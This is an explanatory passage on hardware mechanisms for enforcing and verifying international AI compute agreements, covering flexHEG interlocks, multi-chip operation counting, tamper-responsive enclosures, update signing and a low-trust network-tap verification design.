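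The closer the interlock is to the arithmetic units, the faster it has to be. On an H100, about 3 terabytes a second pass between the chip and its memory, compared with 900 gigabytes over the links to nearby GPUs and 128 gigabytes over the connection to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take the equivalent of 11% of the chip's computing power for memory, 3% for the GPU links and 0.5% for the network connection.

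For a retrofit, they favour the network interface controller (NIC), the device that connects a server to the data centre's network. Operators can replace a NIC with one from another manufacturer, and modern NICs already contain processors and encryption circuits.

A NIC is a good place to monitor a cluster, but much of the computation never passes through it. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, for example, 72 GPUs exchange data over their own fast links. The enclosure would therefore have to surround everything behind the NIC, including the host processors and any disks, or the owner could attach another source of data there.

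Even with a perfect enclosure, the interlock controls only what goes in and out, so it can miss long computations inside. Licence-checking blocks would have the same weakness if they were placed only at the edges of a group of arithmetic units. The interlock can still withhold a result, leaving it of little use to the owner, so designers could aim to prove that no result leaves without approval. That is weaker than proving that no forbidden computation runs, and the interlock still has to determine how much work went into the result and which model produced it.

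How much this matters depends on the rule. A rack of 72 chips as fast as the H100, each doing about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take 22 years to do 10²⁶ operations. Newer chips are faster, but training at that scale still requires many racks, and the traffic between them has to cross the interlocks. A rule about which models may run is much harder to enforce this way, because a large model fits inside one rack. The interlock could compare the weights with an allowlist as they arrive, but the owner could disguise forbidden weights as ordinary data.

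To check what the accelerator is computing, Petrie and Aarne propose that the owner's software declare each operation as the accelerator performs it, such as multiplying two particular matrices. The guarantee processor would repeat a random sample of these operations and compare the results. They suggest making it powerful enough to keep up with one of the 192 multiprocessors in a Blackwell GPU, so that it could recheck about 0.5% of the work. If the owner misdescribed 1,000 operations and each had a 1 in 192 chance of being rechecked, the chance that none would be rechecked is (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.5%. Logging operations as they happen also avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem, because nobody has to predict what a program will do.

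Rechecking the declared operations can't reveal undeclared ones. Ruling those out requires showing that the declared work accounts for the chip's whole capacity, which depends on trustworthy measurements of its speed, activity or power use. The rechecks also depend on genuine readings of the accelerator's memory, and Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard those would be to forge. The interlock therefore comes close to complete mediation for data crossing the enclosure, but not for the computation inside it.

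### Counting operations across many chips

Suppose a rule limits each training run to 10²⁶ operations. An owner with 100,000 chips could exceed that total while each chip stayed far below it, so the interlocks have to combine their counts. Petrie and Aarne outline a method for doing this.

```
at power-on:
    me = new session ID
    log[me] = 0

when my accelerator does c operations:
    log[me] = log[me] + c

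when sending data:
    send log, then the data

when receiving data with their_log:
    for each source s in their_log:
        log[s] = max(log[s], their_log[s])
```

The number of operations used to produce the data on a chip is the sum of the entries in its log. A source that isn't in the log yet counts as zero.

Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a single total, B would report 3,000 and A would add this to its own 2,000, for a total of 5,000. With a separate entry for each chip, A's log contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

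The invariant is that each entry in a chip's log is at least the number of operations by that source that could have influenced the data on the chip. At power-on the chip's memory is empty, so zero is correct. Local work raises the chip's own entry by the number of operations performed. When data arrives, the sender's log already includes all the work that influenced it. For each source, the receiving chip can keep the larger of its own count and the sender's, because a source's count only rises and so the larger count includes all the work in the smaller one. By induction, the total is never too low, however the chips exchange data.

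The proof would fail if an interlock sent its log and then streamed the data while the accelerator kept working, because the later data could depend on operations that the log doesn't include. Petrie and Aarne fix this by adding an allowance for those operations in advance and having the interlock stop the stream if the accelerator exceeds it. The interlock also holds back incoming data until the stream ends.

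A log for a million chips is about 30 megabytes. A NIC that handles 100 gigabytes a second would take 0.3 milliseconds to send it, which is negligible for a transfer of many gigabytes but a serious delay for small, frequent messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some devices could merge the counts for groups of chips.

Data from outside the system is harder for the method to handle. An owner could train a model up to the limit, save the weights elsewhere, restart the chips and load the weights again as "training data". The new logs would start from zero. An auditor could prevent this by inspecting outside data and approving its hash, or the interlock could reject data whose hash is less than three months old. Under the three-month rule, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take ten runs with nine delays between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten delays and get 30 months.)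 Users' prompts can't wait three months, so the interlock would also have to admit small amounts of unexplained data and track the total.

An owner could also train several models, each within the limit, and use them as parts of one system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be less capable than a single model trained with the same total compute, and suggest setting the limit low enough to account for such systems.

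### What a proof could cover

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect the firmware, the software and the guarantee processor's logic to be much easier to verify than the physical defences. Most parts of the design rely on both a property that can be proved and an assumption about measurements or materials.

| Part | What a proof could show | What it would assume |
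|---|---|---|
| Counting | The total is never below the work that the chips report | Each chip's own count is accurate |
| Links between devices | Data goes only to devices with approved keys | The encryption is sound and the keys stay secret |
| Rechecking | The processor compares every sampled result correctly | The memory readings are genuine and the owner can't predict the sample |
| Updates | Every accepted update has enough valid signatures | The signers protect their keys |
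| Enclosure | A sensor alarm always triggers the circuit that erases the keys | The sensors detect every way of breaking in |

One weakness is that each chip's count may be inaccurate. An interlock could derive the count from the accelerator's own counters, the GPU programs it runs or its power use. If every count were 10% too low, the owner could do about 11% more work than the rule allows, even though the proof about the logs would still be valid.

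Checking the signatures on an update is a much better subject for a proof. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode that accepts an update once at least k of n authorised parties have signed it. It ignores repeated names, so signing k times doesn't count as k signatures, but it would count a party twice if the list of signers gave that party two names with the same key. It also doesn't compare version numbers, a check they leave to separate rollback protection. A specification that required k different parties and a newer version would expose both gaps.

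### Enclosures, heat and repairs

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, and level 4 is its highest rating. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with that rating, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers extracted a key from an older IBM device. The makers publish little about their defences, so outsiders can't easily judge them. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they don't know what it would cost per device. That cost matters because an owner may need to open thousands of them.

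A tamper-responsive enclosure might have a mesh of fine wires in its walls that changes electrical resistance when someone drills through it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature or voltage, and a battery keeps them working when the power is off. The enclosure could respond to tampering by discharging a large capacitor into the accelerator to destroy it. Engineers could add this capacitor to existing designs. Another option, building in thousands of antifuses (tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage), requires a new chip.

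These defences are harder to fit around an AI accelerator than around a small security device because an accelerator gives off so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. An enclosure wall between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure could contain the cooler too, but the heat would still have to get out through the wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

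Repairs may be the more awkward problem, because the enclosure should ideally never be opened. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. If every interruption had required repairing one GPU, an enclosure with a single GPU would need opening about once every five years, and one with 72 GPUs about every 26 days. These figures are pessimistic, since many interruptions don't require a repair and spare GPUs inside the enclosure could take over from failed ones. Still, large enclosures, which are quicker to design, are harder to keep sealed, and an attacker who opens one gets access to more chips at once.

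A false tamper alarm could destroy a working accelerator, and the owner might suspect the authority of causing it on purpose. Petrie and colleagues therefore keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor and provide no way to trigger it remotely.

### Changing the rules

Davidad wants the authority to be able to change policies as often as every ten minutes to respond to emergencies. Nobody could review a new proof that quickly. But designers could keep the rules outside the verified code, like a signed list of approved models, so that the proof would still hold if a limit were lowered from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. A new kind of rule, such as a ban on some training method, would need new code and a new proof, and the signers could insist on seeing the proof before signing.

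Deciding who must sign updates is harder. Suppose three states must all approve each update, and the chips lock if they go three months without one. The deadline makes everyone adopt new rules, but any one of the states could shut down every chip by refusing to sign. To avoid this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the current version. Two states could misuse this power by publicly agreeing to stricter rules and then secretly extending the old ones for their own chips. A possible remedy is to keep each state's signing key in a guarantee processor that won't approve two versions for the same period, though the details still need research.

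States could also use a vote in which k of n signatures are enough. A state then needs n − k + 1 votes to block an update by itself. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few, since the other k votes would still pass it.)

To limit the damage from a deadlock, chips with expired rules could fall back on a permanent baseline that allows small clusters to run. This would protect owners from a complete shutdown, but nobody could reliably force them to install a fix for a loophole in the baseline.

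Davidad also wants updates to be able to permanently rule out certain future rules, so that owners can trust the promise of no surveillance. Petrie and colleagues, who include Davidad, think early versions probably can't do this. It would require a formal language for rules and a bottom layer of firmware that must be correct from the start, because nobody can update it. The promise is also hard to define. For example, a rule that requires a weekly licence doesn't make the chip send anything, but the authority could refuse licences to owners who don't report on their work. Those owners would be under surveillance even if a theorem correctly stated that the chip never sends reports.

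Making updates optional is a simple way to restrict future rules. Owners will install only the updates that give them more freedom, so the rules can loosen but not tighten. That could suit an agreement that starts out very strict, but it would prevent the authority from responding to a newly discovered danger.

Another disadvantage of strict enforcement is that if one state secretly found a way around the rules, its rivals' chips would still enforce them. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, because the other states could drop their own limits as soon as they detected a violation.

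### Verification without a shared trusted chip

A flexHEG agreement needs either a guarantee processor that both sides trust or two processors, one from each rival bloc, that must agree with each other. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya recommends giving up on mutually trusted processors. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

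The proposed system works as follows.

1. Devices called network taps copy all the traffic in and out of a group of servers. They send the inspecting state only hashes of the traffic, and the owner keeps the data.
2. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the taps send. The owner recalculates the hashes to confirm that the taps are leaking nothing else.
3. Later, the inspecting state picks hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to a few isolated computers inside its own data centre.
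4. One of these computers belongs to the owner, one to the inspecting state and one to a third party. Each repeats the recorded computation and checks it against the rules, and a verdict leaves only if they agree.

Both sides have to trust only simple parts, such as glass splitters and one-way optical links, which they can examine under a microscope. As with inspections of chips, a small random sample can catch widespread cheating. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,000 random checks would probably find at least one.

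Formal verification is still useful here, but each state would apply it to its own equipment. Fast, untrusted accelerators can repeat the computation without access to the owner's claimed answer, while a small trusted device compares the results and controls what leaves. Cankaya cites an earlier research design, TrustGuard, whose checking circuit took 3,543 lines of hardware code, only slightly more than the code for devices that researchers have verified with Knox.

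The system can't stop an owner from running a forbidden model, but it makes the violation likely to be discovered afterwards. That deters a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, but not one that is willing to leave the agreement. Its advantage is quick installation, since Cankaya wants a system that states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the hardware's cost.

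Complete mediation remains a problem, although the boundary is now around the servers. The owner must be able to communicate with them only through the taps, but could try radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold such hidden channels below about a kilobit a second, but not to eliminate them. At that rate, copying out a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years, but roughly 125 characters of text could still get through every second. The limit would therefore do much more to prevent the theft of a model than to prevent someone from secretly asking it questions.

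### Prototypes

Published prototypes cover only pieces of these systems. A flexHEG prototype built by April 2025 measured power use in detail from outside the accelerator. By then, researchers had also used existing confidential computing to test a model without showing the model to the tester or the test questions to the developer.

For the low-trust system, the engineering company Amodo Design has assessed network taps and run early experiments on proving that a machine's memory has been wiped. Cankaya has used an emulator to reproduce a small language model's output exactly, which the repeated computations require. Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a tamper-resistant version of the filter that removes hidden messages from network traffic, but nobody has built one yet.

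None of the flexHEG papers or Cankaya's draft describes a guarantee processor, an interlock and a secure enclosure working together on an AI accelerator.

Petrie and Aarne proposed a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million, which would include a tamper-evident enclosure and an interlock in the NIC. Their estimates for the parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting integration. The estimates date from April 2025, before AI agents had verified xv6, so the software and its proofs may now take much less work. AI agents are less likely to reduce the work on the enclosure, because engineers have to build it, run it hot and let skilled attackers try to break in.
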